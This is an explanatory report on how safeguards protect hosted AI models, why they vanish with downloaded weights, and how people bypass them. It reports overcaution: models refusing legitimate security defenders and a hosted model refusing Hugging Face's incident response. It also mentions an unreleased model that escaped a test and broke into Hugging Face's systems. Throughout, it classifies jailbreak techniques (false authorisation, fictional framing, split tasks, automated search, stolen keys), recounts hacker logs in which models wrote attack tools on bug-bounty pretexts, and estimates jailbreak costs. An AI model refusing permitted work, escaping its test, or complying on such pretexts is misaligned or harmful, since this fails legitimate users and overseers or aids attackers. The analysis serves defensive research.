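# Bypassing safeguards on hosted AI models and enforcing use policies on downloaded ones

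## What protects a hosted model, and what is lost when its weights are downloaded?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. The weights hold whatever the model learned, including grammar, chemistry, how to write code, and a tendency to refuse certain requests. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

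A hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers. Users type into an app or have their software send requests through a programming interface (an API), and they receive only the answers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work this way. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes for download, as Meta did with Llama and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. People often call such models "open source", but most releases leave out the training data and training code, and some carry restrictive licences.

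Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, which changes its weights. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to write medical notes, or a university might adapt one to a minority language. Some hosted services let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. Someone who downloads a model can fine-tune it on their own, with any examples they like.

Running a downloaded model takes the weights, a machine with enough memory and a program to load them, such as Ollama, which is free and popular. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a 293-day scan of the internet that found about 175,000 computers whose owners had left Ollama open to outsiders. The most common models had 8 to 14 billion weights, and 72% of the compressed formats observed were 4-bit ones, which store each weight coarsely to save memory. Exposed machines may not be typical of private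 ones, but the figures give an idea of what people run on ordinary hardware. The largest open-weight models need far more powerful hardware. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that serving and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise, so a user may have to rent servers or pay a company to run the model for them.

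### One request through a hosted service

A hosted model can have several layers of safeguards against requests such as writing ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes these layers for one model in some detail, and Anthropic has published similar accounts of its Claude models.

The user needs an account, and the provider may ask who is behind it. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic requires a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie for certain capabilities, and organisations also give a registration number. Besides discouraging criminals, these checks let a provider set different limits for different customers. In OpenAI's tests of proof-of-concept exploits (working demonstrations that an attacker could abuse a software flaw), Astra completed 92% of tasks under Daybreak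 Blue, a setting for vetted security defenders, but 2.4% under ordinary access, which is the most a would-be extortionist could get.

Next, the request goes through a safety classifier, a separate automated system that screens messages and can block them. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out messages that touch on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, then a slower model that checks the responses to those messages against a list of threats and blocks the high-risk ones. Anthropic intends its classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to block ransomware, among other uses. Such classifiers cover only chosen subjects. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, for instance, do not cover scams that involve no malware, although the company has separate classifiers for some related topics.

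If the request gets through, the model may still decline. Refusal training teaches it to do so, and the effect is stored in the weights. With the other safeguards switched off, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of hostile cyber prompts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The comparison somewhat favors Astra because automated attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models, and neither figure estimates the refusal rate in everyday traffic. Still, a determined user who faced only Astra's refusals would have had some success.

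Screening continues while the model writes its answer. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI's activation classifiers track patterns of activity inside the network. When a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the service pauses the text on the user's screen while a second check determines whether to block it. Another monitor reads the model's written reasoning and its actions, but OpenAI built it to catch a model that oversteps its user's instructions, and it is not the main defence against a user who asks for ransomware outright.

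A check on any single message might miss the ransomware project if somebody split it into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several sessions. Accounts that cross OpenAI's risk thresholds later go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, put it on stricter settings, or suspend or ban it. For apps that other businesses build on OpenAI's API, an optional identifier lets OpenAI act against one end user without cutting off the rest.

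Any of these layers can fail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that making a model fully robust is probably impossible, and the company relies on the layers in combination, which security engineers call defence in depth. A provider can also repair a layer after it fails. In June 2026 the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it imposed export controls on the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so on 12 June it suspended Fable 5 for everybody. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. Anthropic maintains that the bypass exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. Even if that is right, the episode shows that a host can withdraw a model from every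 user and return it with a new safeguard in under three weeks.

### The same request on a laptop

Someone who downloads an open-weight model instead needs no account and, once the download finishes, no internet connection. Their requests go directly to the model and its answers come directly back, so the developer doesn't know that anyone has made a request.

Once a model's weights are downloaded, the only safeguards left are refusal training and whatever the developer kept out of the training data. The model may well refuse at first to write ransomware, but that refusal depends on weights stored on the user's own disk. The user can fine-tune or edit them, or download a copy that someone else has already altered. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards,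 and that the most a developer can hope for is to make this laborious.

Developers can publish filters alongside the weights, and a business running a customer chatbot may want to use them. But they do little to stop an extortionist, who can leave them switched off. Casper and colleagues and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) both call disabling them trivial.

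| Safeguard | Who operates it on a hosted model | Does it survive download? | Can the developer update or withdraw it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and identity checks | Provider, sometimes through a verification firm | No | Hosted: yes. Downloaded: nothing left to update |
| Classifier on requests | Provider | No, unless the owner chooses to run one | Hosted: yes. Downloaded: only by offering a new filter, which the owner can ignore |
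| Refusal training | Developer, who trains it into the weights | Yes, until someone alters the weights | Hosted: yes, by changing the model. Downloaded: only by publishing a new version, which the owner can ignore |
| Screening of reasoning and answers | Provider | No, unless the owner chooses to run it | Hosted: yes. Downloaded: only by offering a new tool, which the owner can ignore |
| Account review, suspension and bans | Provider | No | Hosted: yes. Downloaded: no account to act on |

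The last column is probably the most important. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing the model, but existing copies would keep working and their owners could keep sharing them. Tse and colleagues make the general point that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can undo the release.

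The developer also can't see how people use downloaded copies, which makes this problem worse. A host that notices a pattern of abuse in its traffic can investigate, close the accounts and train a better classifier, but the developer of an open-weight model may not know that there is anything to fix. If it does find a flaw and publishes a corrected version, people who want to exploit the flaw will keep using the old one.

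A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can put account checks and classifiers back around it. That company is then responsible for designing and maintaining these protections, which cover only the people who use its service.

### Terms of service and licences

Most developers publish a use policy, a list of things people may not do with the model. The list may be much the same for hosted and downloaded models, but its legal basis differs.

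A hosted model's use policy is part of the terms of service, which users must follow to keep their access. Anthropic may ban an account for repeated violations. The user can appeal, but the company doesn't need a court order first, because it controls the servers and can cut off access itself.

A licence gives permission to use a copy that the developer has already handed over. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for companies, explains that open-weight licences typically let people download, run and modify the weights. Many add conditions, such as limits on commercial use, a list of unacceptable uses, a duty to credit the developer, or a ban on using the model to train a competing one. Someone who breaks these conditions may face a legal claim, but their copy of the model still works. To act on the breach, the developer would have to discover it, identify who was responsible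 and persuade that person or a court to act.

### Jailbreaks and uncensored models

A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting a hosted model that gets past its safeguards. Companies define the term slightly differently. OpenAI defines jailbreaks in its model tests as prompts that get around refusal training, whereas Anthropic also includes prompts that fool the classifiers. The difference matters when comparing success rates, because a prompt that gets past the model alone may fail against the full service.

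Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock. Anthropic calls a jailbreak "minor" if it reaches only borderline material, which its classifiers block as a precaution, and "narrow" if it unlocks one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak works for most harmful requests in an area, such as cyberattacks, without a redesign for each request. Providers worry most about universal jailbreaks because a serious attack usually takes help with many separate steps, and a person with only narrow jailbreaks would need a new one for each step.

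An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it seldom or never refuses requests, even without clever prompting. A jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged and works only until the provider notices and blocks it, whereas an alteration to downloaded weights lasts as long as the file does, and anyone who copies the file can use it. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, found that altering models this way had recently become much easier. The people NPR interviewed mentioned legitimate uses for such models in cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks.

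### What open weights are good for

Many developers publish their weights even though they lose central control of the model by doing so. Most of the benefits of publishing come from that same loss of control.

Privacy is the clearest reason to download a model's weights. A hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send confidential records to another company, and the model works where the internet connection is poor. Researchers also benefit, because some work on how models function internally requires direct access to the weights. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1, whose release let outsiders do independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Cost is another reason. Cooley reports that companies are adding open-weight models as the fees for hosted ones rise and many everyday tasks turn out not to need the strongest model. However, an organisation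 that runs its own model takes over security, usage monitoring and content safeguards, and it may have no provider to compensate it when an output causes legal trouble.

Open weights also make users independent of a supplier. Customers who had built their work around Fable 5 lost access to the model for nearly three weeks in June 2026 because its developer was in a dispute over one government's rules. A copy of an open-weight model on a company's own hardware would have kept running. Tse and colleagues extend the argument to countries, arguing that open weights spread the ability to build and govern AI beyond a few firms and states. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced their framework jointly with Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models and has an interest in the conclusion. But *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which argues against releasing the weights of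 the most capable systems, gives nearly the same list of benefits.

The two sides mostly disagree about how capable a model can be before the risks of release outweigh the benefits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous". Tse and colleagues leave out that qualification when they cite the report, a significant omission in a framework about frontier models.

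## How do people get past the safeguards on hosted models?

Refusal training makes a model unlikely to comply with harmful requests, but it leaves the model's knowledge in place. A model that refuses to write ransomware has usually still learned how malicious code works. A jailbreak can draw on that knowledge if it makes an answer more likely than a refusal and gets both the request and the answer past any classifiers the provider runs.

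### Two weaknesses in training

Most explanations of why safeguards can be bypassed go back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, then among the strongest models. *Jailbroken* argued that jailbreaks exploit two weaknesses in how companies train models.

Wei and colleagues called one way that safety training fails "competing objectives". A model learns to predict ordinary text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims usually agree, but a prompt can make them conflict, so that refusing would mean breaking a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text in an unlikely way. The model then sometimes answers the harmful request. Wei and colleagues doubted that bigger models would fix this, because the conflict lies in what the training rewards. For example, InstructGPT's training formula penalizes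 drifting far from the original model and getting worse at predicting ordinary text, and safety training has to overcome both penalties.

The other weakness is mismatched generalization. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, covers far more languages, formats and codes than safety training does. The model can therefore understand requests in forms that its safety training didn't teach it to refuse. Greater ability can make this worse. GPT-4 could read requests in one common text encoding and answered some that it would have refused in plain English, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, gave no harmful answers to such requests because it couldn't read them.

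Wei and colleagues also tested their competing-objectives explanation. They took two prompts designed to create a conflict and made near-copies without the element that caused it. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to about a quarter of the test requests with the original prompts and to almost none with the altered ones. This is decent evidence that the conflict mattered, though the companies kept their training data secret and the researchers could only infer what had gone wrong inside the models.

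Later work supports the idea of mismatched generalization fairly well. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) trained "student" systems to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher, using simulated drones and language-model agents that handled customer records. The students learned the practised tasks about equally well from both teachers, but safe behaviour carried over to new tasks much less reliably. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds evidence from attacks that combine several techniques. The same fault also produces needless refusals. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes a recent Claude Sonnet model that refused a harmless question about buying some computer code because the question used financial vocabulary.

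The evidence on competing objectives is less direct. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) held 126,000 conversations with three small commercial models that reason before they answer. They asked for help making regulated drugs, using pairs of similar prompts. One prompt in each pair included a classic persuasion technique, such as an appeal to authority or shared identity. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The starting figure isn't informative by itself, because the researchers had picked drugs that the models neither always refused nor always helped with. But compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and technique. Their best guess is that models absorb human habits of deference from their training text, and that human raters then reward cooperative answers. That would be a case of helpfulness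 competing with safety, although the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

Neither weakness predicts which prompts will work on which models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two weaknesses a "prominent hypothesis" and said that researchers did not understand the specific reasons for failure well enough.

### The provider can't check who is asking

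Better training could in principle shrink both weaknesses, but even a model with neither couldn't always tell legitimate requests from malicious ones. An administrator who wants to test her own server and an intruder who wants to break into it can send exactly the same message. The provider can see the message, the account and perhaps an identity document, but it usually can't see who owns the server, and an identity document doesn't show what its holder intends.

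The problem extends beyond hacking. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at the US military academy at West Point, argues that once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, the critical question is "what the model agrees to do, for whom, and on what pretext". The model has to rely mostly on the user's own account of who they are and why they are asking.

Some people lie to the model about who they are or what they are doing. Google (2025) reported that hackers were posing as students and researchers to get around the safeguards on its Gemini models. In one case, somebody asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system that they had already broken into, and Gemini declined. The same person then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, a legal competition in which players hack practice systems, and Gemini helped. They kept using the pretext for several weeks.

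Making models more suspicious of such claims hurts people who are telling the truth. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting vague and unhelpful answers as refusals. The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which a student mentioned being authorised and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers reworded the first group to leave out the authorisation, the rate fell to 13.7%, so mentioning it seems to have made refusal more likely. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to associate such statements with jailbreaks.

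This result needs some caution because the models are old and the published rates imply that only about 6% of the prompts mentioned authorisation. Still, it seems to conflict with Google's case, where a false claim worked. Both probably happen, since a model that cannot check what users say will sometimes accept false claims and sometimes refuse honest people. Training can reduce one error by increasing the other, but it cannot remove both.

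### The main classes of bypass

*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 272 studies of attacks on language models and defences against them. The table groups the main attacks into classes, which overlap because many attacks combine several techniques. It also adds stolen access, which requires no trick in the prompt. The API key in the last row is a secret code that identifies a customer's software to the provider.

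| Class | What the person does | Safeguard it strains | Defence that answers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims of authority or purpose | Invents a job, a permission or a good reason | Refusal training, since the model has only the user's word | Checks outside the conversation, such as special access for vetted customers |
| Fictional framing | Presents a real request as part of a story or role | Refusal training | Training on such requests, and a classifier that judges the answer whatever story surrounds it |
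| Disguised text | Writes in a form that the model can read and the safeguards may miss | Refusal training and the classifier on requests | Screening by systems about as capable as the model, including checks on its answers |
| Split work | Spreads a harmful project over harmless-looking requests | Any check on one message at a time | Review of whole conversations and accounts |
| Automated search | Has software try many variations and learn from the replies | Refusal training and classifiers | Training against machine-made attacks, and action on accounts with many blocked requests |
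| Stolen accounts or keys | Uses a paying customer's access | Account and identity checks | Spotting unusual use and cancelling the access |

A defence against one class of jailbreak may not stop another. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play jailbreak that Wei and colleagues tried on it failed. The model even refused a harmless request in the same format. But for each harmful request in their main test set, at least one of their other methods worked.

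To defend against disguised text, Wei and colleagues proposed safety-capability parity, meaning that a safeguard should be as sophisticated as the model it protects. A small classifier will miss a harmful request written in a code it can't decode. Parity adds cost because the provider has to run a second strong model alongside the first. OpenAI's two-stage screening is a compromise, but it misses harmful messages that the fast classifier doesn't flag for further checking.

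Disguising a harmful request can also make it less likely to work. Hong and colleagues found cases in which a model answered a plainly worded harmful request but gave no harmful answer after an attack rewrote it, sometimes because the rewritten version was too hard for the model to follow. A low attack success rate in a test may therefore reflect a model's limited ability rather than its safety.

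Providers review whole accounts partly to catch users who split a prohibited task across several requests. Hong and colleagues conclude that screening each turn separately is insufficient when an attack builds up over a conversation. When a model works as an agent and runs commands on a computer, a check on its final answer may come too late, since it can't undo what the model has already done.

Automated search takes more requests than a fixed prompt and often needs a second model to write them. This makes it expensive and, on a hosted service, can attract the provider's attention. Stolen access is less noticeable because the traffic appears to come from an established customer. Providers respond by closing accounts and have also gone to court over stolen keys.

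### What hackers' own logs show

One of the best sources on what criminals do in practice is a study published on 4 August 2026 by Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco. Its researchers collected the records that AI coding tools such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave on a user's machine, including the user's prompts. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*) that the hackers had exposed these files online by mistake. Some of the hackers also seemed to be using companies' stolen accounts and keys.

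Talos sorted the activity into three kinds. Some people used AI to write malicious software. Others used it to expand criminal operations, and one of them built a chatbot to cheat people out of cryptocurrency. A third group used it to look for security flaws, often describing the work as a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws in its software.

Most of the time, users claimed to have permission or to own the target, and the model went ahead. Calling the work a contest or a bug bounty was often enough. The researchers found no elaborate disguises or encodings. Some users split a project across sessions and files. The crypto fraudster saved a general claim of authorisation in the tool's memory, so it applied to every later session. The makers of a hacking toolkit called Hephaestus split each operation into narrow jobs for more than a dozen AI agents, none of which had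 the whole plan. Talos found little or no sign that the models had objected. The toolkit's operators broke into a series of systems, mostly in Southeast Asia.

In two of the cases a model did object, but with little effect. In one, a user with little programming skill wanted a tool for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many machines at once. The user claimed to be testing protection for a home network, and the model asked some questions about the target and then wrote the software. The user didn't mention Android televisions until afterwards, and already seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them. The model resisted repeatedly from then on, while the user insisted that the devices were their own virtual machines, but it had already written the basic tool.

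The other concerned a bulk-mail operator with tens of millions of records. He wanted to find out which addresses still worked by sending each one a message that looked like an account notice from Tubely, an old website of his. The model at first distinguished between tidying a company's own mailing list and writing to strangers, and it called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the operator replied that about 50 million people had once been in Tubely, the model concluded that the recipients were Tubely users and that "the ethical question evaporates". Some of the data files were named after other companies, but the model explained this as internal labelling, which the operator had never claimed.

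These failures have different causes. In the first, the damaging facts came out after the model had done the work, so better judgement at the start would not have revealed them. In the second, the evidence against the operator's claim was already in the conversation, and a model less inclined to help might have kept to its original view.

Several models asked apparent novices for proof of permission, such as a link to the bug bounty or a written agreement, before they would test a company's systems. One assistant was inconsistent with the same Brazilian Portuguese-speaking user. It refused to run an exploit against a working website without written permission, and it declined to build a form for stealing passwords. In other sessions, a brief claim to own the site was enough to get its help with password attacks, including one that tried about 1.9 million passwords without success.

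### What the logs can't show

Talos concludes that safeguards "did not provide much protection". The logs support this for the cases Talos describes, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often safeguards fail.

The files Talos recovered come from people careless enough to leave them exposed, and more careful criminals may behave differently. The files also probably over-represent projects that made some progress, since someone who gives up after a first refusal leaves little behind. Talos gives no total number of users, attempts or refusals, so nobody can calculate a success rate from its study. It also rarely says which model or version was involved, which makes it hard to judge whether a newer model would have done better. In some cases the conversations are missing altogether. For a French-speaking hacker who collected data from 54 targets, Talos recovered instruction files, tools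 and results, but no record of what the model accepted or refused.

The logs mostly come from commercial tools, so they are also poor evidence of how many attackers use other models. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* (August 2026) reports that state-backed groups moved to self-hosted models after providers banned them, and Lawfare found that open-weight models were already speeding up attack work for expert users. Such users would rarely appear in the logs. One user who does appear switched to an uncensored model when a commercial one refused.

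Google's observations, which come from the provider's side and don't depend on a hacker's mistake, confirm that a false pretext can work. Neither Google nor Talos compared compliance with and without a pretext, but the persuasion experiment by Meincke and colleagues made a similar comparison. Appeals to authority raised compliance from 25% to 35%, a clear effect but far from a reliable way to get past safeguards. The prompts in that experiment weren't much like a hacker's claim to own a server, so the numbers don't apply directly. They are still some evidence that the ease Talos saw was partly due to persistence and to which logs happened to survive.

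### Why security work is the hardest case

Cybersecurity defenders have to do much of what attackers do. They try to exploit a flaw to find out whether it is dangerous, and they work out how malware runs so they can stop it. Biasini told Axios that models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who do this for a living.

The Talos logs contain both sorts of user. One had set up a workspace for a private bug bounty, with lists of permitted and forbidden targets and the price of each kind of flaw. The model helped to produce more than 40 findings, and Talos thought the researcher was probably legitimate. Another user, who spoke Chinese, also gave an innocent purpose, describing the work as a contest. But the targets seemed to be live services, including surveillance cameras whose footage the user wanted to watch without an account. Talos says it couldn't tell from the logs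 whether some of these users were working for a client or had made the client up to persuade the model. A model is unlikely to do better in the middle of a conversation.

Stricter safeguards therefore also hinder defenders. In the student competition, Campbell and colleagues found that models refused most often where help mattered most. They refused 43.8% of requests to strengthen a system's defences and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, but none to read through activity logs. The models seemed to react to how closely a request resembled a harmful one. Cisco Talos describes a case from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest model hub. Hugging Face asked its usual hosted model to help investigate, but it refused. The company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

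Talos calls this delay the "safety penalty" and says that attackers don't face it. But in Talos's own logs, the would-be denial-of-service attacker spent a long time arguing with a model that had stopped cooperating, which suggests that attackers are delayed too. Still, the delay probably harms a company in the middle of an emergency more than a criminal who can try again tomorrow.

Bianco (2026), in *Sorry, I can't help with that*, a newsletter from the same group, wants security teams to be able to set their own safeguards and lift particular ones when someone with authority approves. A team that runs its own model can already do this. A provider that offered it on a hosted model would first have to decide who counts as a security team, which again means checking who is asking. The provider could check once per customer, using documents and contracts, whereas a model has to decide in every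 conversation with only the user's word to go on. But the provider would then depend on the customer to keep other people from using its accounts and keys.

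## How much effort does it take to bypass a hosted model's safeguards?

The Talos logs show that hackers get past safeguards, but not how much work it usually takes, since failed attempts leave few traces. Researchers measure the effort by running their own attacks on models. They report the share of harmful requests that a model answers, whether a single jailbreak works across a whole area, how many hours an expert spends, or how much the attempts cost. How secure a model appears can depend on which measure they choose. In July 2026, one group found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, days after OpenAI disclosed that another group had developed several, often within hours.

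### What a success rate leaves out

Suppose a prompt gets a harmful answer 5% of the time. If each try is independent, someone who sends it 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, because the chance that all 20 tries fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A reported success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of tries.

Repeating a plain harmful request rarely gets past a model's safeguards. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues, who work with the California research nonprofit FAR.AI, sent 360 harmful requests to each of four leading models, ten times each and with no jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 answered none of the requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered 15 at least once.

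Long attacks are harder to complete. If an attack takes 50 steps and a trick has a 90% chance of working on each step, without retries, the whole attack succeeds only about once in 200 attempts. That is why providers worry most about universal jailbreaks. OpenAI says that serious help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that the effort grows "exponentially" if each turn needs its own jailbreak. This is plausible if one refusal ends the project. If the attacker can retry each step, the effort would grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

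Someone also has to judge whether an answer was harmful. Academic studies often checked only whether the reply opened by agreeing to help. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, says this test no longer works in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. OpenAI now trains its models to respond without giving the dangerous information, so a person who asks how to build explosives may get a list of licensed pyrotechnicians. A test that checks only for agreement would count that reply as a successful jailbreak.

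### FAR.AI's test of 1,500 combinations

Timm and colleagues started with 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published papers, code sites and online forums. They rewrote most of them because providers tend to block prompts that have circulated widely. Twenty-three of the techniques can carry a harmful request by themselves, and the others strengthen the request, disguise it or follow it up. According to Gleave, almost none of the techniques work alone.

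The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, far too many to test. The team used software to pick 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses) put together another 500 by hand. Both sets covered the 23 main techniques about evenly.

The 360 requests covered chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, with 72 in each area. The harmful purpose was plain in half of them. The other half were technical questions with no stated purpose, and outside specialists had reviewed these. The team used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, to write many of the requests.

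Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in three stages. They first tried each combination on 8 requests per area. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it worked on at least half of those, they ran it on all 72. They called a jailbreak universal in an area if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests there (75%). A smaller OpenAI model scored each answer for compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful details it contained, and an answer had to pass on all three.

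| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Average cost of finding one at random | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | $58 | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | $278 | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists | 0 |

The expert's combinations worked about 12 times as often as random ones on Grok and about 26 times as often on Gemini. The expert chose from the same 67 techniques, but knew which ones usually help and left out the rest. Each model best resisted the expert in the same areas where it resisted random combinations. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively and didn't find new kinds of weakness.

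*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, overstates one of them by saying that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked in every area. The paper counted any jailbreak that was universal in at least one area, and random search found none that was universal in biology on any of the four models.

Biology seems to be different because companies worked on it first. Google's service blocked at least 97% of plain biological requests before Gemini began to answer, but almost none in the other areas. Gleave says that companies' voluntary commitments focused on biology and that safeguards take about a year to get right. He also says that harmful requests are easier to separate from legitimate ones in biology than in chemistry, so Google might not get equally good results by extending the same filter. Blocking plain requests up front is clearly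 not the only defence, since OpenAI's service blocked few plain chemical or explosives requests this way, yet GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreaks in those areas either.

### From a hit rate to a price

To get the $58 and $278 figures, the team divided the money it spent on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Working backwards, it spent about $3,650 on Grok's 1,000 random combinations and $5,000 on Gemini's, or $3.65 and $5.00 per combination. If a fraction *p* of combinations work, a random search needs 1/*p* tries on average to find the first. The expected cost is therefore the cost of testing one combination divided by the hit rate:

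- Grok 4.5: $3.65 ÷ 0.063 = $58
- Gemini 3.1 Pro: $5.00 ÷ 0.018 = $278

These are averages, and the actual cost varies widely with luck. At Grok's hit rate, about half of searchers would succeed within 11 combinations, for around $40. One in 20 would need more than 46 and spend at least about $170.

The prices cover only what a provider charges for using its model, not the labour of collecting the techniques, building the software and writing the test requests. An attacker who had to do that work would spend far more, while someone who copied a finished jailbreak from a friend would spend nothing. Timm and colleagues say that, for anyone without their tools, the figures are useful for comparing models but aren't real prices.

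A second, more elaborate estimate is for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak but wants to be sure it is reliable. This attacker tries each combination on 8 requests, drops it if fewer than half work, and tests the rest on 103 requests in total. That many requests is usually enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%.

The second estimate corrects for near-duplicates, because the researchers regard a model with ten separate weaknesses as more exposed than one with ten versions of the same weakness. They measure the overlap between each pair of jailbreaks by dividing the number of techniques that both use by the number that either uses, ignoring any technique common to every combination tested. Suppose two equally reliable jailbreaks have four techniques each and share three. They use five different techniques between them, so their overlap is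 3/5, or 0.6. The pair then counts as 1.25 jailbreaks instead of 2, which raises the estimate by a factor of 1.6. If the two used identical techniques, they would count as one jailbreak and the estimate would double.

This correction is hard to justify for an attacker who picks combinations at random. If two combinations in 1,000 work, the chance of picking one is the same whether or not they resemble each other. The overlap is probably more useful for predicting what would happen after a repair, since a provider that blocked one idea would also block its near-copies.

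The estimated cost depends greatly on the method. For cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, the simple average is $24 and the second estimate is $206. An attacker who skipped the 8-request screen and ran the full test on every combination would pay an estimated $954. But Grok was the cheapest model to break and Gemini the next cheapest under every setting the team tried, so the ranking is much more reliable than the dollar figures.

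### What finding nothing proves

Random search found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but a few could easily exist among the combinations it never tried. If 3 in every 1,000 combinations worked, 1,000 random draws would all miss about 5% of the time (0.997^1000). The search therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above roughly 3 in 1,000.

There are more than 100 million possible combinations, so a rate of three in 1,000 would mean about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The result is compatible with there being none or hundreds of thousands.

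The $14,000 floor comes from the same reasoning. When the researchers found no jailbreaks, they put the rule-of-three limit into their cost formula as if it were the real hit rate. The floor applies to the average cost of a random search, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If 3 combinations in 1,000 worked, about a quarter of searchers would find one within their first 100 tries.

The floor also can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, because it is the same for both models, as it is for Grok in biology. A larger test that found nothing would raise the floor even if the model hadn't changed. For the 500 expert-guided combinations, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 6 in 1,000, but this applies only to the sort of combination this expert would choose.

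Errors by the automated judge also make the count less certain. On 600 answers that humans also assessed, the judge wrongly counted 2.3% of the unsuccessful jailbreaks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If it missed successes evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. Its misses probably cluster among borderline answers, so the true requirement is likely lower, but the published counts for Grok and Gemini may well be too low. There is less reason to suspect missed successes on the stronger models, because human reviewers checked 200 answers from the slightly older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no jailbreaks after a second look at the disputed ones.

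### Attacks that adapt to the target

FAR.AI's most important omission was attacks that revise the prompt based on the model's reply. Timm and colleagues say such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, but running them across so many combinations and requests would have cost too much. They also tested models only in chat, not as agents, and didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct.

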